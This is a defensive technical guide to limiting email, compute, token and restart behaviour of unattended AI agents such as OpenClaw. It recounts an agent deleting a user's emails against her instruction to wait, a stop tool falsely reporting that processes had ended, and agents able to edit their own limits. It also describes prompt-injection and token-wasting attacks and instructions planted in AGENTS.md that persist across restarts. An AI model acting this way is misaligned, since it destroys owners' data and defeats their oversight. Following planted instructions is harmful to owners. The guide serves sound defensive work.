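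OpenClaw's own Gmail tool, *gogcli* (2026), requests the gmail.modify scope and two scopes for mail settings by default. One of the settings scopes allows changes to filters, so a hijacked agent could add a filter that hides all the bank's warnings from the owner. When connecting the account, the owner can limit access to sending only, or to reading and sending.

The tool also has options that block sending or block all changes, but whoever runs the command sets them, so a hijacked command can leave them out. A copy on SkillsMP of the tool's instructions for agents recommends relying on such options and keeping the account's permissions broad, so that the owner doesn't have to reconnect the account when the agent needs something new. This is poor advice for an agent that has a shell and runs unattended. The instructions make an exception for accounts that serve a single bot, which is another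 reason to give the agent its own account.

*Gmail No Send*, an OpenClaw add-on listed on ClawHub, has the same weakness despite its name. It can read and draft mail but has no code for sending it. However, a security review on ClawHub found that its credential carries both the gmail.compose and gmail.modify permissions. Another program that obtains the credential can use it to send mail.

A broker can provide the missing separation between drafting and sending. It gives the agent messages to read and saves the text of the agent's replies as drafts. The credential that could send those drafts stays in the broker.

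### Whom the agent may write to, and how often

A recipient allowlist would do most to prevent theft by email. In Google Workspace, an administrator can put the agent's account into its own organisational unit and apply the "Restrict delivery" setting, as Google's *Restrict email messages to authorized addresses or domains only* explains. If the agent then writes to an address that isn't on the list, Gmail returns the message. Google's servers enforce the rule, so it still holds if an attacker steals the account's credential.

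The setting works in both directions, so the agent also receives mail only from listed addresses. Anna would have to list each supplier anyway. She should list full addresses rather than all of gmail.com, where anyone can open an account. Google warns that users who can post to Google Groups may be able to get around the restriction, so the agent's account shouldn't be allowed to post to them. Free Gmail accounts don't have the setting, so the broker has to check each address for those accounts.

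Even with an allowlist of recipients, the agent can send the wrong document to an approved person. If an attacker has broken into an approved supplier's mailbox, the attacker can also read whatever the agent sends there.

Workspace can also limit the number of recipients per message. Google's *Set max recipients for outgoing Gmail messages* describes a rule that counts the "@" signs in the recipients header and rejects the message if the count reaches a chosen number. That number has to be one higher than the limit, so an administrator enters 4 to allow three recipients.

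Google's standard sending limits are meant to stop bulk spam and are far too high to restrain an agent. A paid Workspace account can send 2,000 messages a day, to as many as 10,000 recipients in total. An account that reaches a limit can't send anything for up to 24 hours.

The broker might allow an agent that normally sends five emails a day to send up to ten messages an hour and 30 a day, with up to three recipients each. Even a completely hijacked agent could then reach at most 90 recipients a day. A separate limit of three replies per conversation per day would catch a slow loop, such as the one in which an agent kept answering emails it had already answered. These caps would not prevent the theft of a single document, which takes only one message.

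A delay gives the owner a chance to catch that message. The broker can hold each email for 15 minutes and notify the owner's phone of the recipient, the subject and any attachments, with a button to cancel. The broker needs its own queue because Gmail's "Undo send" lasts 30 seconds at most. At night, it can hold messages until morning. Suped's *How to prevent sending emails to specific domains in Gmail* describes a cruder version in Workspace, where a rule can quarantine outgoing messages until an administrator reviews them.

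A delay queue holds each outgoing message for a while, then sends it unless someone objects. Because messages go out by default, the queue suits routine mail to people the agent has written to before. It is also a convenient place to catch duplicate messages after a restart.

### The deleted inbox

An agent's email account should also have limits on deletion. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, Summer Yue's agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. She then asked it to review her real inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and wait for her approval, but it deleted emails without her permission.

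The real inbox was much larger. It filled the model's input, and OpenClaw compacted the session by replacing older text with a shorter version. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said the agent lost her instruction to wait during compaction. The agent then moved hundreds of emails to the trash or the archive.

*The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes Yue's own account, in which she calls the incident a "rookie mistake". The other reports also rest on her posts. She is credible because she had direct knowledge and the story embarrassed her, so there is little doubt that the agent deleted emails. The cause is less certain. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that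 she could find, but might have missed one. The researcher Kate Crawford claimed that the agent deleted the "entire inbox", while other reports say it deleted hundreds of emails.

Three limits would have kept the damage small. With gmail.modify or an equivalent permission, the agent can move messages to the trash but can't empty it, and Gmail keeps them there for 30 days. A broker that allows 20 deletions an hour would have stopped the agent after 20 emails. The owner also needs a way to stop the agent from a phone, with a pause button in the broker or by revoking the agent's access in the mail account's settings. Archiving needs a cap too, because finding hundreds of archived messages among thousands of others can take hours.

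### When should a person have to approve?

Yue had told the agent to get approval before each deletion, but only in the prompt. If the broker enforces the same rule by holding each deletion until the owner approves it, compaction can't remove the rule.

A well-known weakness of approvals is that people stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, slightly more than the company found earlier.

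Anthropic also tested how often people catch a dangerous command. In the experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. They knew it was an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

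An automated check, in which a second model reviews each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%). The testers refused only six of the commands it allowed, so adding a tired human reviewer would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check its default, and the testers had no work of their own to lose. The study also covered shell commands, which are harder to read than a prompt like "Send bank-statement.pdf to someone you have never written to?", so an owner would probably catch more than 13.6% of such emails. But the decline after many prompts is likely to apply to email too, and too many prompts lead people to turn them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

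People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections aren't about safety, since a user may just want a different plan, but they suggest that people read plans before answering.

An agent's owner should get few approval prompts, each covering a whole decision. Three kinds of action justify a prompt: the first email to a new recipient, any outgoing attachment, and the deletion of more than 20 messages. For a clean-up, the broker that carries out the agent's email requests can ask once whether to move, for example, 312 messages from nine senders to the trash, and attach the list. The broker should write the prompt from the actual request, with the exact address and file names, because a hijacked model could describe the action misleadingly. If nobody answers, the broker should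 not carry out the action.

Some actions should be blocked outright, without asking the owner for approval. NVIDIA recommends a list of forbidden actions that no approval can override. For a mailbox, the list could include permanent deletion and changes to filters. If the remaining prompts arrive many times a day, the owner should add regular correspondents to the allowlist before clicking "approve" becomes a habit.

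### Why a verified sender is not an authorised one

Mail servers use three standards to check where a message came from. With SPF, a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server adds a digital signature that the receiver can check against a key the domain publishes. Either check can pass for a domain other than the one in the "From" line that people see. DMARC therefore requires at least one check to pass for the "From" domain, and lets that domain's owner ask receivers to reject messages that fail.

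These checks stop a stranger from typing the supplier's address into the "From" line. They are worth enforcing. Workspace's "Restrict delivery" setting, for example, rejects mail from domains it can't verify with SPF or DKIM. A broker can read the results from a header the receiving mail server adds. The broker must ignore any similar header already in the message, because the sender could have forged it.

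Passing all three checks shows that the message came through the domain's mail system. An attacker who has registered a similar-looking domain or stolen the supplier's password can easily pass them. A genuine email from the supplier can also contain someone else's hostile text, for instance in a quoted message or an attachment.

Even a genuine sender may have no right to give the agent orders. The researcher who filled up Doug and Mira's mail server, for example, didn't need to forge anything. Sender verification should filter which messages reach the agent, but the owner should give orders through a separate channel, such as a chat account paired with the gateway. The agent should then treat any email that asks for a payment, a document or a change of settings as a request for the owner to consider, whoever sent it.

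### Ten large attachments

In that test, a little over ten emails with attachments of about 10 MB each put the mail server out of action. Email carries attachments as text, in an encoding called Base64 that turns every three bytes into four characters. A 10 MB file therefore becomes about 13.3 MB, and ten of them come to about 133 MB. Google's usual limit of 25 MB per outgoing message applies before encoding, so it wouldn't have stopped any of these emails.

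Shapira and colleagues give no quota for the mailbox, so nobody can calculate exactly which settings would have saved it. For an agent's mailbox with 1 GB of free space, these would be reasonable:

- **Size limit:** refuse any incoming message larger than 10 MB after encoding. This leaves room for about 7.5 MB of attachments, enough for most invoices.
- **Quota:** accept no more than 50 MB a day from all senders who aren't on the allowlist, taken together.
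- **Alert:** tell the owner when those senders reach 25 MB in a day, and when the whole mailbox is 80% full.

The size limit alone would have blocked all ten emails, which were 13.3 MB each. Unless something other than size caused the failure, this would have kept the account usable however much the mailbox could hold. An attacker who knew the limit could send 9 MB messages instead. The third would bring the total to 27 MB and set off the alert, and the 50 MB daily quota would block the sixth. At 50 MB a day, filling the free space would take 20 days, and the owner would get a warning on the first day.

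The receiving mail server has to enforce the size limit and the quota, because a broker can check a message only after it has taken up space. If the provider doesn't offer these settings, the owner can keep the agent's address private and forward mail to it through a filter that skips large messages. Those stay in the owner's mailbox, which usually has far more room.

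## How should computing resources, running time and token spending be capped?

An agent's commands can use up a machine's resources even when incoming mail has a size limit. A faulty script can use all the memory, start thousands of processes, or keep running for weeks after everyone has forgotten it. Each call to the model also costs money, and the operating system doesn't track that spending. An owner therefore needs kernel limits on memory, processor time and the number of processes, a time limit on every job, and a separate token budget.

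### Limits on a group of processes

A new process starts in the same Linux control group as the process that created it, so a limit on the group covers a command and everything the command starts. Heo (2015) explains in *Control Group v2*, the kernel's official documentation, that a group's limits also apply to any groups inside it, so a command can't escape them by creating its own group. By default, a group has no resource limits.

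Docker and systemd, the program that starts and supervises services on most Linux machines, have options that write to the kernel's control files, so most owners don't need to do it themselves. Docker's options also work on a Mac, where Docker runs its containers in a Linux virtual machine.

The table gives reasonable settings for one agent's commands on a machine with four processors and 8 GB of memory. The gateway should run in a separate group so it keeps running when the kernel kills a command.

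| Resource | Control group file and value | systemd | Docker | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, soft limit | memory.high: 4G | MemoryHigh=4G | No standard option | The kernel slows the processes and reclaims memory |
| Memory, hard limit | memory.max: 5G | MemoryMax=5G | --memory=5g | The kernel kills one or more processes |
| Swap (memory moved to disk) | memory.swap.max: 0 | MemorySwapMax=0 | --memory-swap=5g | The kernel keeps the group's data in memory |
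| Processor time | cpu.max: 300000 100000 | CPUQuota=300% | --cpus=3 | The processes pause briefly |
| Processes and threads | pids.max: 256 | TasksMax=256 | --pids-limit=256 | The kernel refuses to start more |
| Disk writing speed | io.max: 8:0 wbps=50000000 | IOWriteBandwidthMax=/dev/sda 50M | --device-write-bps=/dev/sda:50mb | Writes wait |

In the last row, "8:0" is the kernel's number for the disk, and this number differs between machines. Docker's swap option sets the total of memory and swap, so setting it equal to the memory limit leaves no swap.

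The memory values are based on measurements of coding agents. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code on 144 programming tasks without limits. Claude Code itself used about 185 MB, but the commands it ran often pushed the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB, usually for only a second or two. The heaviest task averaged 264 MB but peaked at 4,060 MB, just under the soft limit in the table. An agent that only handles email would probably need much less. After a normal week, an owner can adjust the limits based on the highest values recorded in the files memory.peak and pids.peak.

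Zheng and colleagues object that a limit set at peak memory use wastes over 90% of the memory, because agents need the peak amount less than 2% of the time. This matters to a cloud company that wants to fit dozens of agents on one machine, but much less to someone with a single agent, because memory.max doesn't reserve memory, so other programs can use whatever the agent leaves free.

The agent must not be able to change its own limits. If the gateway runs as a systemd user service under the owner's account, a hijacked command from that account can raise the limits. Running the agent as a system service under a separate account prevents this, as does running it in a container without access to the control files. An agent with administrator rights on the machine can remove any of these limits.

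### A runaway memory allocation

A buggy script might load the same file into memory again and again. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, memory use rose by as much as 3 GB per second. At that rate, the script would reach 4 GB in under two seconds.

At 4 GB, the kernel slows down the group's processes and tries to reclaim memory, for example by dropping cached copies of files that it can read again later. The swap limit is zero, so the kernel can't move the script's data to disk, and the script's memory use keeps growing, but more slowly.

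At 5 GB, the kernel can't free enough memory, so its out-of-memory killer kills a process in the group. Processes outside the group aren't affected, so the gateway and the owner's browser keep running. Without the limit, the script would have filled all 8 GB, and the kernel could have killed any program on the machine.

By default, the kernel's out-of-memory killer may end only one process and leave the rest of a broken job running. Writing 1 to memory.oom.group, or setting OOMPolicy=kill in systemd, makes the kernel kill every process in the control group.

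The soft limit never kills anything by itself. Heo recommends it where an outside program monitors the group and can grant more memory or end the job. If the group is unmonitored at night, a soft limit alone could leave a script running very slowly for hours. A hard limit alone kills without warning, so it makes sense to use both.

### A command that keeps starting processes

A "fork bomb" is a program that starts copies of itself, which start more copies. If the number of processes doubles each time, it grows from one to 256 in eight steps, which can take well under a second. Heo notes that a fork bomb is likely to use up all the processes the system allows before it reaches any memory limit, which is why Linux has a separate limit on the number of processes.

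At 256 processes, the kernel refuses to start another and returns an error. It doesn't kill the existing processes, which may keep trying to start more. The limit also counts threads, the parallel strands of work inside a program, so a web browser or a large test suite may need a higher value.

The processor limit then keeps the machine usable, so the gateway still gets processor time and the owner can log in. The setting "300000 100000" allows the group 300,000 microseconds of processor time in every 100,000-microsecond period, which equals three full processors. If the fork bomb keeps all four processors busy, it uses up its allowance after 75 milliseconds and waits for the remaining 25.

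The agent probably can't clean up. Its next command would start in the same full group, so the kernel blocks it, even if it is a command to kill the other processes. A person or program outside the group has to stop them.

### Per-process limits and disk space

The shell command "ulimit" sets an older kind of limit that mostly applies to each process separately. It can cap a process's memory, processor time, number of open files, and the size of any file it writes. The kernel refuses requests that would exceed the memory or open-file limit, but it normally kills a process that exceeds the processor-time or file-size limit.

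Per-process limits do little to restrain a program that starts many processes, since 100 processes limited to 1 GB each can still allocate 100 GB in total. The limit on the number of processes counts everything the user account is running, so if the agent shares its owner's account, the owner's browser counts toward it. The file-size limit is the most useful of these for an agent because it stops a single log file from filling the disk. It is set with LimitFSIZE in systemd and through the "--ulimit" option in Docker.

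Disk space needs a separate limit because control groups don't cap it. Their io.max setting limits only read and write speed, and a command held to 50 MB per second can still fill 20 GB in under seven minutes. A disk quota limits how much one user account can store, so it works only if the agent has its own account. The account can exceed the quota's soft limit for a grace period, but the kernel blocks further writes at the hard limit.

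Docker can limit a container's disk space only with certain storage set-ups. It is often simpler to give the agent's workspace its own partition or a fixed-size disk image. When that fills up, the agent's writes fail but the rest of the machine keeps working. Some temporary folders are held in memory rather than on disk, and according to Heo, the files in them count towards the group's memory limit.

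### Time limits, and why killing one process is not enough

Some runaway jobs, such as the endless scripts that the agent Ash started, use hardly any memory or processor time, so only a time limit ends them. Two minutes for an ordinary command and 30 minutes for a whole task are reasonable starting values. Background jobs need a limit too, even if it is as long as a day. In systemd, the setting is RuntimeMaxSec. When a job reaches this limit, systemd stops it and records a failure, so a restart policy may start the job again.

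When the time is up, the harness has to stop the right processes. On Linux, a process keeps running after its parent ends, and another process becomes its new parent, usually init, the first process on the machine.

Li and colleagues tested how coding agents stop background tasks. In all five runs, Claude Code's stop tool reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running under init. The task's ID referred to a wrapper around the program, so stopping the wrapper left the program running. Codex CLI stopped the right process by sending Ctrl-C to its terminal session. Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool to stop them.

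These were scripted runs of one version of each program, and a later version of Claude Code may behave differently. They still show why an owner should check the machine's process list after a stop rather than rely on the agent's report.

Killing the whole control group solves this. Writing 1 to the group's cgroup.kill file makes the kernel kill every process in it, including those whose parents have already ended. Heo states that this also catches processes that start during the kill, which a script that kills processes one by one could miss. Li and colleagues didn't test this remedy, but it is a documented kernel feature and doesn't depend on the agent's own list of tasks.

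By default, "systemctl stop" sends a termination signal to every process in the group and kills any that remain after 90 seconds. Docker's stop command signals only the container's main process, waits up to ten seconds, and then kills it, which ends everything else in the container. If a harness runs many commands in one long-lived container, stopping a single command may leave its child processes running, so the owner may have to stop the whole container.

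The kernel can also pause a group. Writing 1 to cgroup.freeze stops its processes until someone unfreezes them, so the owner can inspect a suspicious job before deciding whether to kill it. Frozen processes keep their memory, but their network connections may time out.

None of this affects work the agent has handed to another program. A job in the system's scheduler, a container started through Docker, or a process on a rented server belongs to a different group, so the owner has to cancel it separately.

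### Why token use grows faster than the work

A language model doesn't retain earlier calls, so the harness sends the conversation so far with each new call, and the operator pays for the same text many times.

Suppose the first call of a task contains 20,000 tokens of instructions, notes and tool descriptions, and each step adds 2,000 more. Ignoring the model's replies, *n* calls then use this many input tokens:

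20,000*n* + 1,000*n*(*n* − 1)

Answering the supplier's question about invoice 212 might take three calls and 66,000 tokens. A task with 20 calls uses 780,000 tokens, and one with 100 calls uses 11.9 million, about 15 times as many. Many providers charge less for text they have recently processed, so the bill may grow more slowly than the token count. Even so, limiting the number of calls is one of the most effective ways to limit spending.

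Heartbeats cost money even when the agent has nothing to do. One every half hour, at 20,000 tokens each, uses 960,000 tokens a day. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, that is $2.88 a day, or about $86 a month. An hourly heartbeat halves the cost. Using an ordinary script to check for new mail and wake the model only when there is some avoids most of the cost.

Safety checks that use a second model also consume tokens. In Li and colleagues' experiments, Claude Code's automatic permission check used 30,000 to 180,000 input tokens for each action it reviewed, while Codex CLI's used about 6,000. These checks should have their own budget, so that they don't stop working when the agent uses up the main one. Both programs blocked the action whenever the check itself failed, and actions should also be blocked when the checking budget runs out.

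### Token limits and where to enforce them

Several token limits are needed because no single limit catches all overspending. In the table, a turn is everything the agent does in response to one message or heartbeat. A task is a whole job, which may take several turns and involve sub-agents.

| Limit | Example | Where to enforce it | What it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per turn | 20 model calls | Harness | An agent that keeps calling tools after one message |
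| Per task | 1 million tokens, including sub-agents | Harness, or a proxy if each request carries a task label | Repeated attempts at a job that can't succeed |
| Per day | 3 million tokens | Proxy between the agent and the model provider | Many small tasks that add up |
| Per sender | 150,000 tokens a day for anyone not on the allowlist | Gateway | A stranger who runs up the owner's bill |
| Per month | An amount the owner can afford to lose | Provider account | Spending with a stolen key |

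The daily limit leaves about 2 million tokens after the heartbeats, enough for about 30 questions like the one about the invoice. The limit per sender allows two such questions a day. An attacker can write from many addresses, so the gateway should also set a combined limit for all unlisted senders.

The harness can enforce detailed limits because it can match each call to its task. But the agent may be able to change the harness's settings. When Li and colleagues turned off permission checks, all three coding agents could write to their own settings files. The researchers didn't test whether the changes took effect, but a budget stored in such a file is not a reliable last defence.

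A proxy outside the sandbox is harder to tamper with. If it also holds the provider's key, the agent can't call the model without going through the proxy. But the proxy can't identify who sent the original message unless the gateway adds a label.

A spending limit on the provider account is the only one that still applies if someone steals the key and uses it elsewhere. The owner should check whether the provider's limit blocks further calls or only sends a warning. Prepaid credit with automatic top-ups turned off is a simple alternative. A separate account or project for the agent keeps its limit from blocking the owner's other work.

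A slow loop can stay under even a strict spending cap. Shapira and colleagues originally counted about 60,000 tokens in total for the relay between Ash and Flux. Even if all of them had been used in one day, that would be only 2% of the daily budget in the table.

A limit on turns or duration catches such a loop even if it uses few tokens. The gateway could end any conversation after ten agent messages without one from a person, or 30 minutes after the first message. The timer has to run from the first message, because one that restarted with every reply would never run out. The turn limit should apply to each conversation separately, since a limit on the whole agent would also stop heartbeats, which are meant to run without a person.

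### Token budgets under attack

An attacker can also try to waste an agent's tokens. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a budget system for this threat in *Bounded Autonomy*. They assume that the attacker can change the documents, tool results and error messages that the agent reads, but can't alter the program that keeps the budget or bypass the proxy that handles all model and tool calls.

The system divides each task into a fixed plan of subtasks. Each subtask receives its token budget once, when the subtasks before it are complete. Retrying, restarting or renaming a subtask doesn't give it a new budget. The system confirms that a subtask is finished by checking records, for example to see whether an order's status has changed, instead of accepting the agent's word.

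Chen and colleagues set the token budget for each type of task by recording how many tokens subtasks needed without an attack, taking a value near the top of that range, and adding 2%. If the first request of a subtask is unusually large, the budget rises to cover it.

Before each model call, the proxy reserves enough tokens for the full request and the longest reply it allows. For example, it reserves 46,000 tokens for a 30,000-token request with a maximum reply of 16,000. If the reply is 1,000 tokens long, the proxy deducts 31,000 from the budget and releases the other 15,000. It refuses any call that the remaining budget can't cover, so total spending can't exceed the cap as long as the provider enforces the maximum reply length. Calls and running time have separate limits. In the experiments, each task was limited to 100 model calls, 400 tool calls and 35 minutes, and each tool call was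 limited to two minutes.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 simulated customer-service tasks, mostly for airlines, shops, phone companies and banks. They compared it with an agent that had the same plan but none of the new controls. Without an attack, the controls did not lower the success rate and barely changed token use. With the model Qwen3.8-Flash, both agents completed 76% of the tasks, and token use rose by 0.2% with the controls. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the controls raised the success rate from 83% to 86%, and token use fell by 1.4%.

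They then ran three attacks. The first added up to 512 KiB of repetitive text to a tool's result. The second inserted up to four messages of 128 KiB that told the agent to keep them in its conversation, so their tokens counted again in every later call. The third returned up to four false timeout errors that told the agent to try again. The table shows the strongest version of each attack with the Qwen model.

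| Attack | Average tokens per task without the controls | With the controls | Change in tokens | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversized tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | −76.9% | −3 points |
| Text that stays in the conversation | 274,700 | 212,800 | −22.5% | −14 points (57% to 43%) |
| False timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | −5.1% | +5 points (43% to 48%) |

The system clearly limits the damage from oversized results. The benefit is much smaller for the false errors, partly because four errors waste few tokens. The experiment is therefore little evidence about a loop that runs all night. The small changes in success rate could be chance, since three to five percentage points on 127 tasks is only about four to six tasks.

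Chen and colleagues also didn't compare their system with a simple cap on the size of tool results, which is one part of their proxy. That cap alone might have achieved much of the 76.9% reduction, without the plan, the budgets or the checks of completed work.

The design suits a company whose agents repeat the same kinds of task. It needs a plan for each task, records that can confirm completion, and examples from which to calculate budgets. Chen and colleagues calculated theirs from 354 training tasks. Someone who asks an assistant to "sort out my trip to Lisbon" has none of these. But an assistant's owner can still adopt two of the design's rules by reserving tokens before each call and making retries draw on the original budget.

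### Stopping a job without losing the work

Every cap will sometimes stop a job that the owner wanted to finish. Tight limits are hard to set because agents' resource use is unpredictable. When Zheng and colleagues ran the same programming task three times, it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds. Peak memory ranged from 197 MB to about 4 GB across tasks, and the length of the conversation was almost no help in predicting it. A cap should therefore be several times the typical value. The median task in their tests took about eight minutes, so a 30-minute limit leaves a wide margin for similar work.

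Limits on repetition need particular care because they can interrupt normal work. In 136 of the 144 tasks, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row, so a rule that stopped agents after three consecutive runs would have interrupted nearly every task. One agent ran the same test command 56 times in a row. Programmers often do this too, since they test again after each attempt to fix a bug.

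Jobs that the owner knows will take a long time, such as a nightly backup, should have their own control group with a longer time limit. Raising the limit for all commands would also let a hijacked command run longer.

Stopping an agent suddenly can leave its task unfinished. Chen and colleagues set aside 10% of each task's token budget for recovery, with at most three attempts per task and no refills. When a subtask ran out of tokens or got stuck, the system restarted it from the last confirmed state, without the suspicious text. Under the three attacks, agents completed 55% to 64% of their tasks with this reserve and 21% to 31% without it.

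An owner can build in a similar reserve by setting a warning level below each cap. At 80% of the time or token limit, the harness can tell the model to start no new work, save its files, and write down what remains. At 100%, the harness refuses further model calls and signals the processes to exit, then kills any left in the control group after 30 seconds. The second stage must not depend on the model, because a hijacked or confused agent may ignore the warning.

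A program can't delay a memory kill, so it has no time for any of this. The harness should save the conversation after every step, in a folder that the commands can't change. Long-running scripts should save their results as they go, such as after every 100 files. The kernel also counts how often a group exceeds its soft memory limit, and a small program outside the group can watch that count and trigger a save. But memory use can rise by gigabytes in a second, so the warning may come too late.

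Putting each command in its own control group inside the agent's larger one reduces the loss further. The kernel can then kill one oversized command without stopping the harness or losing its conversation. Zheng and colleagues built a system around this idea, but their early results cover delays on shared machines, not how much work the system saves.

Actions outside the machine are the hardest to resume. If the kernel kills a command while it is sending an email, it may be unclear whether the message went out. Chen and colleagues' system repeats an action only after checking that it didn't happen the first time. For email, the broker can search the sent folder before accepting the same message again.

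## When should a stopped agent start again by itself?

After an agent crashes or is killed for using too much memory, a supervisor such as systemd on Linux, launchd on macOS, or Docker for containers usually restarts it. If the supervisor stops retrying too early, the agent stays off, and the owner may not notice until a supplier complains. Unlimited restarts may repeat a crash thousands of times or bring back an agent that its owner meant to stop.

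OpenClaw's *Gateway service and process* describes two opposite restart failures on macOS. In the first, which affected versions before 2026.5.26, the gateway could crash if it opened a connection while a sleeping Mac had briefly switched off its Wi-Fi. After several crashes in a row, launchd stopped restarting it, and the agent stopped responding on its chat channels for minutes or hours. Logging in or opening the dashboard prompted launchd to try again, so the gateway was running by the time anyone checked. In the other, two OpenClaw services on the same Mac interfered with each other, and the gateway restarted every few seconds without handling messages.

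### What OpenClaw and Hermes install

On Linux, OpenClaw installs its gateway as a systemd user service under the owner's account. The service file in OpenClaw's *Linux app*, from May 2026, has "Restart=always" and "RestartSec=5", so systemd starts the gateway again five seconds after any exit. Neither this file nor the older installer code in *systemd unit* sets a limit on the number of starts, so systemd's default limit applies.

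Hermes Agent's installer also sets up a systemd user service, or a launchd service on a Mac, according to Nous Research's *Nix & NixOS Setup*. Hermes uses repeated restarts on purpose. Nous Research's *multi profile gateways* explains that a second gateway exits with code 75 if another one is already serving its profile. The supervisor keeps restarting the second gateway until it can take over, so a strict limit on starts would break this arrangement.

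Installers change, so owners should check their own machine. For OpenClaw, the command "systemctl --user show openclaw-gateway.service" lists the settings in force.

### Limits on repeated starts

Docker has four restart policies:

| Policy | After a crash | After a normal exit | After "docker stop" | After "docker stop" and a reboot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no (the default) | Stays off | Stays off | Stays off | Stays off |
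| on-failure:5 | Restarts, up to five times | Stays off | Stays off | Stays off |
| always | Restarts | Restarts | Stays off | Starts again |
| unless-stopped | Restarts | Restarts | Stays off | Stays off |

For an unattended agent, Docker's "unless-stopped" policy is usually better than "always" because an agent the owner has stopped stays stopped after a reboot. But "unless-stopped" doesn't limit the number of restarts. Docker waits 100 milliseconds before the first restart and doubles the wait each time, up to one minute. The wait resets to 100 milliseconds once a container has run for ten seconds. An agent that always crashes after 12 seconds therefore never gets a longer wait, and can start about 7,100 times a day.

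In systemd, the Restart setting determines which exits lead to a restart. With "on-failure", a program that shuts down normally stays off. RestartSec sets the wait before each restart. systemd allows up to StartLimitBurst starts within the period StartLimitIntervalSec, and stops restarting the program if it reaches that limit and exits again within the period.

By default, systemd version 255 waits 100 milliseconds before restarting a program and allows five starts in ten seconds (Stapelberg, 2024). A program that crashes immediately reaches that limit in about half a second, so even a brief network failure could leave it off all night. Stapelberg shows how to wait one second instead and turn off the limit. That suits a web server, which costs almost nothing to restart, but an agent may call a paid model each time it starts.

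OpenClaw waits five seconds before each restart, so a gateway that crashes immediately never reaches the default limit on starts. It starts at 0, 5 and 10 seconds, or at most three times in any ten seconds, and can start 17,280 times a day. If each start sends 20,000 tokens before failing, that is about 346 million tokens a day, or $1,037 at an assumed price of $3 per million.

This is a worst case. A gateway that takes ten seconds to crash would start only 5,760 times a day, and one that fails because of a bad setting may never call the model at all. Restarts become expensive when a task itself crashes the gateway, because OpenClaw resumes interrupted tasks after a crash and the same task could crash it again. A daily budget of 3 million tokens would block further model calls after 150 starts, or about 12 minutes, though the restarts would continue.

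OpenClaw has a crash-loop breaker that reduces the damage from repeated crashes. According to *Restart recovery*, after three unclean starts within five minutes, the gateway starts without its chat channels but keeps its controls available. The breaker doesn't stop systemd from restarting a gateway that keeps crashing.

A better policy combines growing waits with a limit over a longer period. These settings need systemd 254 or later:

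| Setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | on-failure | Leaves the agent off after a normal exit |
| RestartSec | 5 | Waits five seconds before the first restart |
| RestartSteps | 7 | Reaches the longest wait in seven steps |
| RestartMaxDelaySec | 640 | Sets the longest wait to 640 seconds, so each wait is double the last |
| StartLimitIntervalSec | 3600 | Counts starts over an hour |
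| StartLimitBurst | 8 | Gives up after eight starts |

The last two settings belong in the file's [Unit] section and the others in [Service]. With them, an agent that crashes as soon as it starts will start eight times in about 11 minutes, and systemd will refuse the next attempt when it is due. The crashes use 160,000 tokens instead of 346 million, and the agent still recovers from a network failure of up to ten minutes. Without the limit on starts, it would also recover from longer failures, but a permanent fault would cause about 142 starts a day and use 2.8 million tokens a day.

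The owner needs to know when systemd stops trying to restart the agent. The OnFailure setting specifies another service to start at that point, such as a script that messages the owner's phone without going through the agent.

### A running process may be doing nothing

A supervisor normally checks only that the process exists. OpenClaw's *Restart and supervision* describes three web addresses for checking its gateway in more detail. A reply from "/healthz" shows only that the gateway is alive, "/startupz" shows whether it has finished starting, and "/readyz" also shows whether its channels are healthy.

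The systemd watchdog can kill a program that hangs. With "WatchdogSec=60", systemd kills the program if it goes a minute without sending a signal. The program should send the signal from the loop that does its work, because a separate timer could keep sending it after the work has stopped. If an owner adds this setting to a program that wasn't written to send the signal, systemd will kill a healthy agent every minute.

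OpenClaw has its own watchdog, a second thread that kills the gateway process if the main thread makes no progress for five minutes. The supervisor then restarts the gateway. If the owner started the gateway by hand in a terminal, nothing restarts it.

Neither watchdog detects an agent that is busy but achieves nothing, such as one that repeats a failing command. A small script outside the agent can detect this by checking for finished work. For example, it could send an alert if heartbeats are due every 30 minutes and none has finished for 65, or if an email has waited more than an hour for a reply. The script should read the gateway's and mail server's records, because a hijacked agent could falsify its own status file.

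Such a script should alert the owner before it restarts anything, since a restart doesn't fix an expired password. It also needs its own limit on attempts. If launchd has stopped restarting the gateway on a Mac, OpenClaw suggests a check every five minutes that starts the gateway if it isn't running. Without a limit, that check would make 288 attempts a day if the fault were permanent.

### What a restart does not clean

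A restart ends the old process and clears its memory, but leaves the files on disk. OpenClaw stores conversations, queued messages and scheduled jobs in these files so that the agent can carry on, and anything an attacker has added to them also survives.

In the AgentWorm experiments, Zhang and colleagues tested how long a planted instruction lasts in AGENTS.md, the agent's instruction file. They restarted the session five times in each of 90 trials, and the instruction was still there at the end of all 90. A file doesn't change unless something edits it, so this result shows that the agent never removed the instruction by itself. The agent carried out the instruction after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on how it had arrived.

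These trials used MiniMax-M2.5, the model most vulnerable to the attack. In a larger experiment, Kimi K2.5 saved the instruction in 65% of trials but carried it out after a restart in only 48%, because it often refused to run the harmful command.

The design of the harness also affects what runs after a restart. When Hermes starts, it loads only a short description of each add-on and reads the full text when the agent needs it. An instruction hidden in an add-on therefore doesn't run automatically after a restart, but it still ran in 40 of Zhang and colleagues' 60 trials on Hermes.

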